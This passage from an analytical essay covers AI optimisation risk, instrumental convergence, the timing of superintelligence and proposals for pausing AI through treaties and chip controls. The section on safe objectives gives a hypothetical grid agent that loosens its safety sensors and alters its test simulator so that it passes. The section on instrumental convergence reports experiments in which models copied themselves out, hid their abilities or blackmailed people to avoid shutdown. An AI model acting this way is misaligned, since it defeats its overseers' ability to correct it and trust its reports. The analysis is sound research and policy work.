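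The fall in true value can be large even when the proxy correlates strongly with it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation system whose designers had underestimated how addicted the user would become. Across 100,000 settings of the system, the proxy correlated at 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction. But the setting with the highest proxy score delivered less than 2% of the satisfaction that the best setting would have. They present this as an illustration of the risk, not as evidence about real recommendation systems.

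Measurements of language models are more reassuring. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, which score answers during training. Scores from one of them, Starling, were roughly normally distributed across 16,000 responses from a chat model. A deliberate search for text that Starling would wrongly score highly raised the score from an average of 0.33 to only 2.24. Results for random strings were less clear. These tests measured the scores rather than the errors in them, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that the errors are independent of quality. They also expect that future sources of reward could have heavier tails, since many real-world quantities do.

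Maier and colleagues cite experiments from 2025 in which reasoning models, told to beat a chess engine, often exploited flaws in the chess software after inferring that they couldn't win with legal moves. This is clear evidence that capable models exploit badly specified goals, but weaker evidence about tails, because nobody measured how true performance changed as optimisation increased.

### Whether an unknown breaking point justifies a limit

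Developers can't express the true goal as a formula, so nobody can measure the tail of the error or work out in advance where further optimisation will start to do harm. Maier and colleagues consider the strong regime a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because a proxy leaves so much unconstrained. They conclude that optimisation needs "a principled limit", which developers could apply by stopping training early or restricting what a model can represent.

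The weakest step in the argument is from "unknown" to "plausible default". None of the theorems establishes which distributions describe real training, and the little direct measurement so far suggests light tails. People can also recognise a bad result without a formula for a good one, so developers could compare the proxy with careful human judgement at several stages of training and stop when the two diverge. This works if results worsen gradually, but not if people can't judge the output or can't undo the first bad result.

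Karwowski and colleagues show that training can be stopped in time without knowing the exact breaking point. Their rule requires only an upper limit on the angle between the proxy's arrow and the true one. Training continues while each step adds enough proxy reward relative to how much it changes the agent's behaviour. With a maximum angle of 30 degrees, for example, training stops when this rate falls below half of the steepest possible rate. The rule prevented the fall in every experiment, but it stopped training so early that between 10% and 44% of the reward was lost on average, depending on the type of world.

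The guarantee also fails if the real angle is larger than the assumed one. The simulated worlds had at most 512 states, and it would be far harder to establish a reliable limit on the angle for a model that writes software or gives medical advice. So Maier and colleagues are probably right that developers of frontier models can't locate the breaking point today, but wrong to treat this as a permanent fact about optimisation.

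Setting a limit is also difficult when nobody knows where the danger begins. Any particular cap may be too high, or so low that it gives up large benefits for nothing. The argument is a good reason to stop earlier than the proxy alone would suggest, but a regulator can't use it to choose a specific cap.

### How much a safe objective would have to contain

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about human preferences a proxy must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximise it. They make no assumption about tails.

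Their model has a designer, an agent and an environment. The designer's true preferences give every outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designer can give the agent only a proxy for these preferences, and does so before the agent has learned how the environment works. The agent then learns how likely each course of action is to lead to each outcome, and takes the course with the highest expected proxy score. The proxy is an outcome-based objective, which means it scores outcomes regardless of the actions that produced them.

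In this model, a catastrophe is performance below a threshold between two baselines. The upper baseline is the best an agent could do knowing nothing about the environment or the designer's preferences. A robot controlled by an untrained network comes close to this. It falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The lower baseline is the performance of an agent that understands the environment perfectly but maximises an objective containing no information about human preferences. Such an agent might rearrange the world into something nobody would recognise. The threshold can be as high as the upper baseline, so even a result slightly worse than harmless uselessness can count as a catastrophe.

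One of their examples is an agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its objective is to reduce outages and pass simulated safety tests. Random changes would probably do little damage. But a very capable agent could reduce outages by loosening the sensor limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the tests still passed. This would make a catastrophic blackout much more likely. The designer could rule out either trick after seeing it, but couldn't list every such trick in advance.

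The main theorem gives the least information that a proxy must contain if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

bits of information about preferences ≥ D ÷ p

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over possible environments. The outcome used is the most reachable one. D measures how far apart the safety threshold and the lower baseline are. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two distributions are, between two weighted coins. One coin lands heads with probability equal to the threshold, and the other with probability roughly equal to the baseline.

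If the threshold is 0.5 and the lower baseline is one in a million, D is about 9 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 9 billion bits, or about 1.1 gigabytes. The bound divides by p because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible. A proxy that identifies one good outcome is no use if the agent can't reach it, so the designer has to supply something like a list of about 1 ÷ p alternatives.

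A gigabyte is a practical amount of information. Marklund and colleagues conclude that the amount required is impractical because of how they interpret the formula. For a coding agent, they say, a single outcome is a whole future history of requests, data and logs, which might take terabytes to specify, and the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. But D depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long it takes to describe one in full. If one history in a million were safe, about 20 bits would be enough to pick out a safe one. D would reach terabytes only if safe histories were almost unimaginably rare. They may be, since most conceivable histories are meaningless noise, but this is an assumption about the world, not part of the theorem.

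The theorem also treats the value of each outcome as unrelated to the value of every other, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about a blackout a minute later. A second version puts outcomes into groups that share the same value, and p becomes the chance of reaching a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly helps. But they assume that every outcome in a group is reachable in exactly the same circumstances, whereas a broad group is normally much easier to reach than any one of its members. If the agent had an even chance of reaching the easiest group, the minimum in the example above would drop from 9 billion bits to 18. The theorem is convincing evidence that safety could require a vast amount of information, but whether it does depends on how well a proxy generalises from the cases people have judged.

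Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. It applies to an agent that pursues the proxy but is penalised for moving away from uninformed behaviour. However little information the designer can provide, some combination of proxy and optimisation pressure beats the upper baseline, which is roughly the status quo. The only condition is that some of the best uninformed choices sometimes turn out better than others, so that a small hint is useful. The result does not include a method for finding that combination or a minimum size for the gain. It therefore supports the idea of constraining capability without showing that any particular constraint would work.

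### Revising the objective and judging actions

All of this applies to a fixed objective defined over outcomes. A designer can instead correct an agent while watching it work, and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of. The designer then doesn't have to foresee every way the agent could exploit the objective, and the theorem no longer applies. Corrections still don't help if they come after irreversible damage. Marklund and colleagues consider this approach promising but leave open when it would prevent a catastrophe.

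Developers could also judge actions directly, for instance by training a system to imitate what a person would do. The system then gains nothing from finding an extreme route to a result. However, people can't easily reward each step toward a cure for cancer unless they know what a good step looks like, whereas they can reward the cure itself without knowing how to find it. Judgements of actions can also be wrong, and a system could learn to exploit the errors.

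Deployed AI models don't quite fit the theorem either. Developers usually stop the training early and freeze the model's parameters, so it isn't explicitly maximising anything when people use it. Marklund and colleagues leave for later research whether a frozen model can still behave as though it were maximising something.

### Instrumental convergence

Revising an objective works only if people can still correct a system that has started to go wrong. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Stephen Omohundro argued that capable agents would tend to resist correction, because an agent can achieve almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, keeps the same goal and gathers resources. Even a chess-playing robot would have a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't win games while it is off. The idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate ones is called instrumental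 convergence.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Alexander Turner and colleagues, 2021) proves that in environments with certain symmetries, the best behaviour for most reward functions keeps more options open. Suppose an agent has to choose between two doors. One leads to a single final state, in which the agent is off, and the other leads to nine different final states. If each of the ten is equally likely to carry the highest reward, the second door is the better choice nine times out of ten. The theorems extend this counting argument to more complicated environments.

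However, training doesn't pick a reward function at random, so what holds for most possible functions may reveal little about the ones developers use. The theorems also concern perfectly optimal agents, and "power" in them means the ability to reach many states, which is quite different from taking control away from people. David Thorstad argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that such results don't establish that AI agents are likely to disempower humanity.

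In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute the claim that a rational agent will protect its current goal. They argue that means-end rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goal. Once the agent abandons the goal, it no longer has it, so it isn't failing to pursue a goal it has.

Maier and colleagues offer a version of the argument that depends less on what is rational. Training favours whatever scores well, and they argue that systems which stay functional and are hard to modify will tend to score better. This largely avoids the timing problem, but it requires training tasks that reward resistance. A system that does short tasks and never encounters an off switch gets no reward for resisting one, although it might still apply skills from other tasks if it encountered an off switch later.

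They also cite controlled experiments in which models tried to copy themselves out of their environment, concealed their abilities or used blackmail to avoid shutdown. The results show that existing models can behave this way, including models that nobody trained to do so. The experimenters designed the situations to set the model's goal against human control, so the results are a poor guide to how often models would do this in ordinary use.

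## Whether a technology can be held back, and what delay costs

If a strong optimiser with a slightly wrong goal might resist correction, the obvious precaution is not to build one. Critics argue that trying to prevent the technology is futile because somebody will build it anyway. They also argue that prevention would be wrong even if it worked, because people would go on dying of diseases that the technology could cure.

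### The technological completion conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, gave the most careful version of the claim that holding back a technology is futile. His technological completion conjecture is that if efforts to develop science and technology "do not effectively cease", people will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". His reason is that better instruments and wider understanding eventually make even a neglected capability so easy to develop that a tiny effort is enough.

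Machines that far exceed human thinking would break no known physical law, so superintelligence is probably a possible technology. The condition also concerns science as a whole, so it would still hold if a treaty stopped AI research but left physics, neuroscience and computing alone. Under the conjecture, somebody would then eventually build superintelligence. Anyone who wants a permanent ban would therefore have to reject the conjecture or stop far more than AI research.

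It is reasonable to reject the conjecture. Bostrom points out that it isn't true by definition and describes two ways it could fail. A capability might be too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort, or people might permanently leave a feasible technology undeveloped while they carry on with everything else. A lasting ban on AI would be an example of the second, so anyone who cites the conjecture to show that such a ban must fail is assuming the point in dispute.

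Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't specify when technologies will arrive, whether in ten years or a thousand, or in what order. Bostrom adds that people may have a capability without using it. The order could matter enormously for AI, because methods for controlling very capable systems might come before or after those systems. The conjecture is therefore an argument against permanent prevention, but it has almost no bearing on delay. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, thinks that people who worry about AI often miss this and treat a temporary delay as equivalent to none.

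### Relinquishment

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued for giving up some technologies in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay in Wired (2000). He worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics because all three might produce things that copy themselves. Unlike nuclear weapons, which need rare materials and large plants, these technologies might need only knowledge, which anyone can copy. Joy concluded that defences against them would take too long to build and be about as dangerous as the threats. That left relinquishment, which means limiting development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

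Joy expected enforcement to be difficult. Inspectors have to tell forbidden work from permitted work, which is hardest when companies use the same methods to make ordinary products. He thought inspections would intrude on privacy and trade secrets, and that scientists would need courage to report violations.

In *Promise and Peril* (2000), the inventor Ray Kurzweil replied that giving up whole fields would push them underground, where the least responsible people would have a monopoly on the expertise. It would also mean telling people with cancer that researchers had cancelled their treatments. But Kurzweil accepted what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a proposed guideline against making machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment, which would leave the rest of nanotechnology alone. The two men therefore disagreed about how much to give up. A narrow rule sacrifices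 fewer benefits and gives people less reason to cheat, but somebody has to know in advance which part of a field is dangerous.

### Earlier attempts at restraint

Past attempts to hold back a technology have had mixed results, and much of the variation comes from who stood to gain by developing it anyway and whether others could detect them doing so.

In July 1974 a group of molecular biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because the results might spread disease. Laboratories held off for about seven months. At the Asilomar conference in California in February 1975, scientists agreed to resume most of the work under containment rules that were stricter for experiments judged more dangerous. A laboratory that cheated might have gained a few months, but it had to publish to get any credit, and publishing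 would have exposed it. Commercial pressure on the rules soon followed. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing to clone the gene for rat insulin used a DNA carrier that the US National Institutes of Health had not yet certified.

AI researchers, like the biologists, have raised the alarm about their own work. But an AI company can profit from a model without publishing its methods, and it loses revenue every month it waits. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* also argues that scientists can sometimes hold back from a race but companies seldom do. Asilomar is good evidence that experts can organise a short pause quickly, but it is poor evidence about a long one because the biologists always intended to start again.

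The United States gave up its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969 without asking for anything in return, which Joy called a "shining example" of holding back a technology. Such weapons take great effort to create but are easy to copy, so American research risked arming the country's enemies. A similar argument applies to AI models, because a thief can copy one in far less time than it took to train.

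The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it inside a nominally civilian organisation, Biopreparat. It could hope to gain a weapon that its rivals had renounced. The treaty had no inspections, and a plant that grows anthrax can look much like one that makes vaccines. When anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments began to grasp the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. The United States, by contrast, has held back from biological weapons for more than fifty years.

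This history also weakens Joy's hope that scientists would report violations, since tens of thousands of people worked in the programme and it stayed largely hidden for well over a decade. In AI, as in biology, permitted and forbidden work look alike. But the largest training runs are easier to spot than a fermenter because they need enormous data centres and a great deal of electricity.

Restraint has worked better for heritable gene editing in human embryos. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. He had hidden the work from most of his colleagues, and it became known only when he chose to reveal it. Apart from a third child from the same experiment, no further births have come to light. Grace notes that countries have held back without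 an explicit agreement, although editing could in principle make them more competitive. But the temptation is weak, because most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can screen their embryos instead, and a government that hoped for cleverer citizens would wait decades for them, whereas a better AI model can bring benefits within weeks.

Nuclear weapons offered a large and immediate advantage, and the early attempt to control them failed. Joy recounts how American officials proposed in 1946 that countries hand over nuclear weapons work to an international agency, but the United Nations never adopted the plan. The Soviet Union tested an atom bomb in 1949, and by 1955 both it and the United States had tested hydrogen bombs that aircraft could carry. The scientists on the original bomb project had been driven by fear of a German bomb, but they carried on after Germany surrendered.

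Efforts to stop nuclear weapons spreading have done much better. Nine countries have them today, far fewer than American officials expected in the 1960s. Tests shake the ground and release radioactivity, and making the fuel requires large plants, so other governments can often detect a programme early. In *How Viable Is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), the technology governance scholar Matthijs Maas argued that shared norms and institutions slowed the spread of these weapons, and that organised groups of experts helped to bring agreements about. Frontier AI also has a few leaders with large facilities, but it has no equivalent of plutonium, because a finished model is only a file.

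Famous cases may also make restraint look rarer than it is, since projects nobody pursued leave little trace. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), Maas collected examples and argued that restraint is more common than people assume. The research group AI Impacts, where Grace works, has studied technologies that people resisted despite strong incentives, including nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Safety rules, public opposition and professional norms held these back without a worldwide ban. Grace adds that American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills about 500,000 people a year.

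Grace also argues that economic forces are weaker than they look. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. This example is less reassuring now than it may have been in 2022, because nobody had committed hundreds of billions of dollars to penicillin, whereas Anthropic alone has about $900 billion in purchase commitments and leases. The benefits of most technologies on Grace's list would also have gone to the public, while the companies that build frontier models collect much of the gain themselves. Her examples do show that slowing a valuable technology is not unusual, but none of them involved an equally valuable technology that several companies and two great powers were already racing to build.

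### Whether rivals have to race

Defectors gain from building AI only if they survive it. Grace shows how much this matters with a simple game in which two players each decide whether to build. A player who builds loses 1 point, and one who builds alone also takes 10 points from the other. With these payoffs alone, each player does better by building, whether or not the other builds. Grace then adds a chance, p, that building destroys everything, in which case each player loses 10 points.

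If the rival holds back, building is worth 9 − 20p on average, so it is the better choice only when p is below 45%. If the rival builds, a player who holds back loses 10, either to the rival or in the disaster. A player who also builds loses 1 + 10p on average, which is a smaller loss if p is below 90%. Between 45% and 90%, each player does best by copying the other, so mutual restraint and a race are both stable.

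Grace chose the numbers for illustration, and they make extinction no worse than losing everything to a rival. If extinction counts as a loss of 100 instead, building while a rival holds back is worthwhile only when p is below about 8%. But the 90% figure doesn't change, because the rival's decision to build has already created the danger. In the game, a second builder adds no further risk, which probably makes racing look better than it is. Even so, the game explains why a government might sincerely prefer that nobody build superintelligence and still refuse to stop first.

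The outcome also depends on what the players believe. A leader who thinks the risk is 2% will build in either version, whatever assurances they receive about the rival. Homeland Security Newswire reports that President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China. Persuading governments that the danger is real may therefore help as much as a treaty, and a treaty may not last unless they are persuaded.

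### The price of a year

The other claim against prevention is that waiting does harm. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day. That is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of everyone alive.

Suppose that a safe superintelligence would save everybody still living from such deaths, and that an unsafe one would kill everybody. Let P be the chance of a safe outcome if developers launch it today, and P′ the chance if they wait a year. If they launch today, a person picked at random survives with probability P. If they wait, the same person has to live through the year and then benefit from a safe launch, and the chance of both is 0.9925 × P′. Waiting is better when

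P′ ÷ P > 1 ÷ 0.9925, which is about 1.0076

So a year's delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a safe outcome by more than about 0.75% of its current level. If the chance is now 80%, the delay has to raise it above about 80.6%.

How much safety progress this requires depends on the starting risk. If the risk is 50%, the reduction needed from a year of research is less than 1% of that risk. At 20% it is 3%, at 5% about 14%, and at 1% about three quarters. Below 0.75%, even removing all the risk would not justify a year's wait. People who think that superintelligence would probably kill everyone should therefore favour delay even if research is slow, as long as they expect some progress.

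### Bostrom's model of when to launch

Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. He assumes people have 40 years left to live on average. After a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the alternative is never to launch, launching increases life expectancy whenever (1 − risk) × 1,400 is more than 40, so a risk of up to 97% would be worth taking. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

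The 97% figure sounds like an argument for haste, but it compares launching now with never launching. A patient who would accept dangerous surgery as a last resort should still wait a month for a better surgeon. Bostrom's later models deal with this choice. In the simplest, safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year, and the best time to wait is

(1 ÷ r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

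Here p is the risk of launching today, r is the rate at which the risk falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the result is negative, it is best to launch at once. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes these results:

| Yearly cut in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 95% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
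| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

A more dangerous technology always justifies a longer delay. Faster safety research often shortens the delay worth accepting, because the work is finished sooner. Very slow research can also shorten it, because waiting then does little to reduce the danger.

Bostrom's model overstates the harm of a short delay. It sets the death rate before launch at 2.5% a year, because a constant rate of 2.5% gives people an average of 40 more years of life. But in a real population most deaths come late in life, and only about 0.75% of people die in the coming year. With a risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, changing the death rate to 0.75% lengthens the best wait from eight months to about eleven years. Eleven years is too long, because the death rate among people alive today will rise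 as they age, but the best wait is still likely to be years rather than months.

Other assumptions matter just as much. If the risk is 50% and falls by only 1% a year, under the basic model it is best to launch immediately. If people also discount the future, so that each year counts for 3% less than the one before, the best wait becomes 29 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good as life now, it is again best to launch immediately. Bostrom is right that waits of a few years are best over a wide range of assumptions, but the model can't settle the argument when research is as slow as pessimists expect.

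### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones asked a related question in *The A.I. Dilemma: Growth versus Existential Risk* (2024). In his basic example, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. Society decides how long to use it, then stops and keeps the wealth. It should continue as long as

growth rate ÷ yearly risk > value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption

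The left side is 10. Jones puts the right side at about 6 for the United States today, so society should start using the AI. As people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying, so the right side rises, and society should stop using the AI when the right side reaches 10.

How long society should run the AI depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value. Under logarithmic utility, a common assumption, society should run it for 40 years, which would make people 55 times richer but carry a 33% chance of extinction. If the benefit of extra wealth fades somewhat faster, society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk is about 4%. Economists have no firm basis for choosing between these assumptions when incomes would be many times higher than any in history.

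The result changes if AI also lengthens lives, as it does in Bostrom's model. A person who is already rich gains little from an extra holiday, but extra years of a good life keep their value. Bostrom notes that Jones's planner tolerates far more risk once AI can also reduce death rates. The case for hurrying therefore depends much more on medicine than on economic growth, and it weakens if narrower AI systems could deliver the same cures.

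### Quality of life and future generations

The 0.75% condition is based only on survival. Including quality of life makes little difference without discounting, because waiting postpones the good years by one year in 1,400. It matters more with a discount rate of 3%. If the chance of a safe outcome is 80% and life after the launch would be no better than life now, people lose almost nothing by waiting a year, because they live just as well in the meantime, and any gain in safety justifies the wait. If life after the launch would be twice as good, the chance has to rise by about 1.9% of its value to justify the wait, and if ten times as good, by about 3.4%.

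Concern for future generations, by contrast, strongly favours waiting. Ordinary deaths don't end humanity, so for someone who cares about its whole future, the main drawback of waiting is the chance that something else destroys civilisation in the meantime. If war, disease and other dangers had a 0.1% chance of doing so each year, a year's delay would only need to raise the chance of a safe outcome by about 0.1% of its current value to be worthwhile. Bostrom credits Binder (2021) with a general version of this rule, under which it is best to launch when the yearly proportional gain in safety has fallen to the yearly risk from other dangers. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

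The 2026 paper sets future generations aside, and critics object strongly to this. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, argues that the paper also ignores what living people want, since few of them would accept a large risk of extinction in exchange for a thousand years of life. He thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before taking such a gamble. On the forum LessWrong, readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* made similar points, and one added that superintelligence might lead to something worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controlled it. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the paper's moral view all things considered, and that working out what each view implies is useful.

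That is a fair defence of the paper as philosophy, but the paper is still of little use as advice, because most people care about humanity's future as well as their own survival. Even a modest weight on the future greatly raises the value of safety, since the future could contain so many people. Häggström's demand for consent is also problematic, because a healthy majority that voted to wait would be deciding for old and sick people too, who, as Bostrom observes, have the most to gain from an early launch.

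Several readers asked why the paper did not give more weight to other ways of extending life. Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine would mean fewer deaths during a delay. In one of his examples, people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. Most of them could then expect to live through a 50-year delay, which would involve only as many deaths as a delay of less than ten years would otherwise. Anyone who wants a long pause therefore has a good reason to support research on ageing.

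### When to pause, and how a pause can backfire

Bostrom advises developers to move quickly until they can build a system with general human-level ability or more, then pause before they deploy it fully ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). Researchers would learn much faster with the real system to examine, and it could help with the work. He expects a burst of progress in the first weeks or months, then about another year of fast progress, then diminishing returns. Across a wide range of assumptions, the best pause lasts from months to a few years.

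He would also let test results decide how long the wait lasts. In one version of the model, developers don't know how dangerous their system is, and they run a new test each time research has cut the risk by another fifth. A dangerous system fails more often, so developers wait longer after repeated failures and launch earlier after repeated passes. He assumes crude tests that can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one.

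A pause can also do harm. If it comes too early, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse a later one. Work may move to less careful countries, or into military programmes if a ban exempts national security. Chips and algorithms may keep improving while AI development stops, so that capability jumps when it resumes. A short moratorium might also become permanent, or require surveillance that outlasts its purpose. Bostrom lists these dangers without estimating how likely they are, so they are reasons to design a pause carefully, but they don't show that a pause would be worse than no pause.

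He thinks the least risky kind of pause is for the leading developer to use up part of its own lead, as Anthropic's six-week delay may have done. This needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But leads now last only a few months, less than many of the pauses that come out best in his models. When the United States and China are level, he suggests that both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors to confirm that the biggest data centres are idle. Going fast first and pausing later would require governments to reach that agreement when each has the most to gain by breaking it. Lifland's plan to pause early would give them more time to negotiate, but researchers would have to do more of their safety work without the system they most need to study.

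## Stopping progress by limiting chips, training runs and research

Two rival governments would agree to a halt only if each could check that the other had stopped. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a full treaty with such checks in mind. MIRI is a Californian non-profit whose leaders expect that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The treaty would stop general-purpose AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades, while letting people continue to use existing models.

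### The MIRI draft agreement

The United States and China would lead, because most frontier development happens there. They would form a council that acts only when all its members agree, and other powerful countries could join later. A technical body under the council would run inspections and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, its director could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

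The main limits apply to training compute, in FLOP:

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Above 10²³, to train an already trained model further | Banned |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² | Free of controls |

The ban's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is below what developers already use. DeepSeek-V3, the base for DeepSeek's reasoning model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows at what size models become dangerous, and because better methods would make a 10²⁴ model more capable by the time a treaty took effect. They would rather limit capability directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. As a precedent, they cite the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which made the naval powers scrap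 dozens of their existing large warships.

Many of the older models are free to download, so no treaty could take them back. The separate limit of 10²³ is meant to stop people from greatly improving them.

Suppose a university wants to train a model with 10²³ FLOP. Its government would first give the technical body the training code, the data and an estimate of the total computation. Inspectors from both the United States and China would then visit the site and check that the code used only methods on an approved list. Either country's inspectors could refuse permission. Once training began, the technical body could ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if the model's abilities looked worrying. The body could also exempt safe activities, such as work on self-driving cars or medical technology, even from the ban.

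The treaty also limits hardware, because none of this would work if people could do large training runs in private. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. At full speed they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Training rarely gets much more than half of a chip's full speed, so a person with 16 undeclared chips could break the ban, but reaching 10²⁴ FLOP would more realistically take four years.

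Governments would have 120 days to find the larger clusters, move them to declared facilities and hand over a register of the chips. They would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. Inspectors would supervise the destruction of broken chips, so that chips reported as scrap don't end up in a secret cluster. Keeping the chips in a few places would also make them easier to disable if a country broke the agreement.

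Enforcement would begin with diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and countries outside the agreement would face export controls on AI chips and the equipment for making them. If a government continued its project anyway, the others could act to disrupt it. In a talk about the treaty, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher listed destroying infrastructure as an option, which would bring all the dangers of deterrence by sabotage.

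The plan depends on stopping early. Scher and colleagues accept that limits on training would not be enough once someone had trained a model that could cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research. Inspectors would then also have to control how people run models, which is more intrusive. Given how much of Anthropic's research Claude now leads, the draft may need such controls sooner than they hoped.

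### Why chips are the point of control

AI progress depends on algorithms, data and computation. People can copy an algorithm or a dataset in minutes, but computation needs chips, which are expensive physical objects. In an interview for Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the Berkeley statistician William Fithian estimated that OpenAI had trained its GPT-6 Astra model on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. Data centres of that size use as much electricity as a small city. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, points out in Persuasion that the Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to track the construction of a large data centre in the United Arab Emirates.

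Very few companies can make the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, describes the main bottlenecks. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only three firms make that memory. A country making frontier chips in secret would have to reproduce much of this supply chain, and according to the survey, a covert factory is infeasible today. In the worst case, governments could stop production altogether.

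Taiwan's status is disputed, so a treaty led by China could hardly admit it as a separate country. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for nuclear power, under which Taiwan accepts international inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Chips that companies have already sold are harder to control. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, finds them considerably harder to track than new ones. New chips will greatly outnumber them, but that won't make the old ones less dangerous, because the danger depends on how many chips are outside the system, not on their share of the world's total.

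Fithian expects a register to be nearly complete, because businesses report expensive equipment to the tax authorities to claim deductions. This argument works well for private companies but is much weaker for a government that wants to hide its own chips, so detecting those would depend more on other countries' intelligence services.

### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a plan to build the restriction into the chips. Fithian, the philosopher Wesley Holliday and a third Berkeley professor summarised it in Mint. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which can run a finished model but are of no practical use for training a new one. Owners would retire their older chips as the new ones became available, apart from some kept in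 internationally governed "scientific preserves" for declared research. The three professors think such a pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

When a model answers a question, the chip passes numbers forward through the network and leaves the parameters unchanged. Training also requires the chip to store the intermediate results, work backward through them and change the parameters. Chip designers can restrict the operations that these extra steps need. They can go further by building one model's parameters into the circuits, so that training cannot change them.

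Chips of this second kind already exist. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) gives the example of the Taalas HC1, which it says has ten times the performance of a graphics processor, the usual type of AI chip. These chips become obsolete as soon as a better model comes out. During a long pause no better model would come out, so the chips would become more attractive and manufacturers would have a commercial reason to support the policy.

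However, small design choices could weaken the restriction. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) describes a research chip design with a built-in model and suggests that future versions could leave a small share of the parameters adjustable. Customers would like to be able to adapt the model to their own work, but adjustable parameters would also allow a little training. Inspectors would therefore have to examine designs as well as count chips.

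Chips that load a model from memory are a greater risk, because running a model and training one use much of the same arithmetic. Much of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into generating attempts, which only requires running the model. A cheat could therefore generate the attempts on permitted chips and use a small hidden stock of older chips for the updates. This would work poorly if the permitted chips had built-in parameters, because they couldn't run the improved model in the next round. It could work well if the chips loaded models from memory, unless they were locked to approved models. Holliday says designers could add such a lock, so the risk would depend heavily on how hard it was to break.

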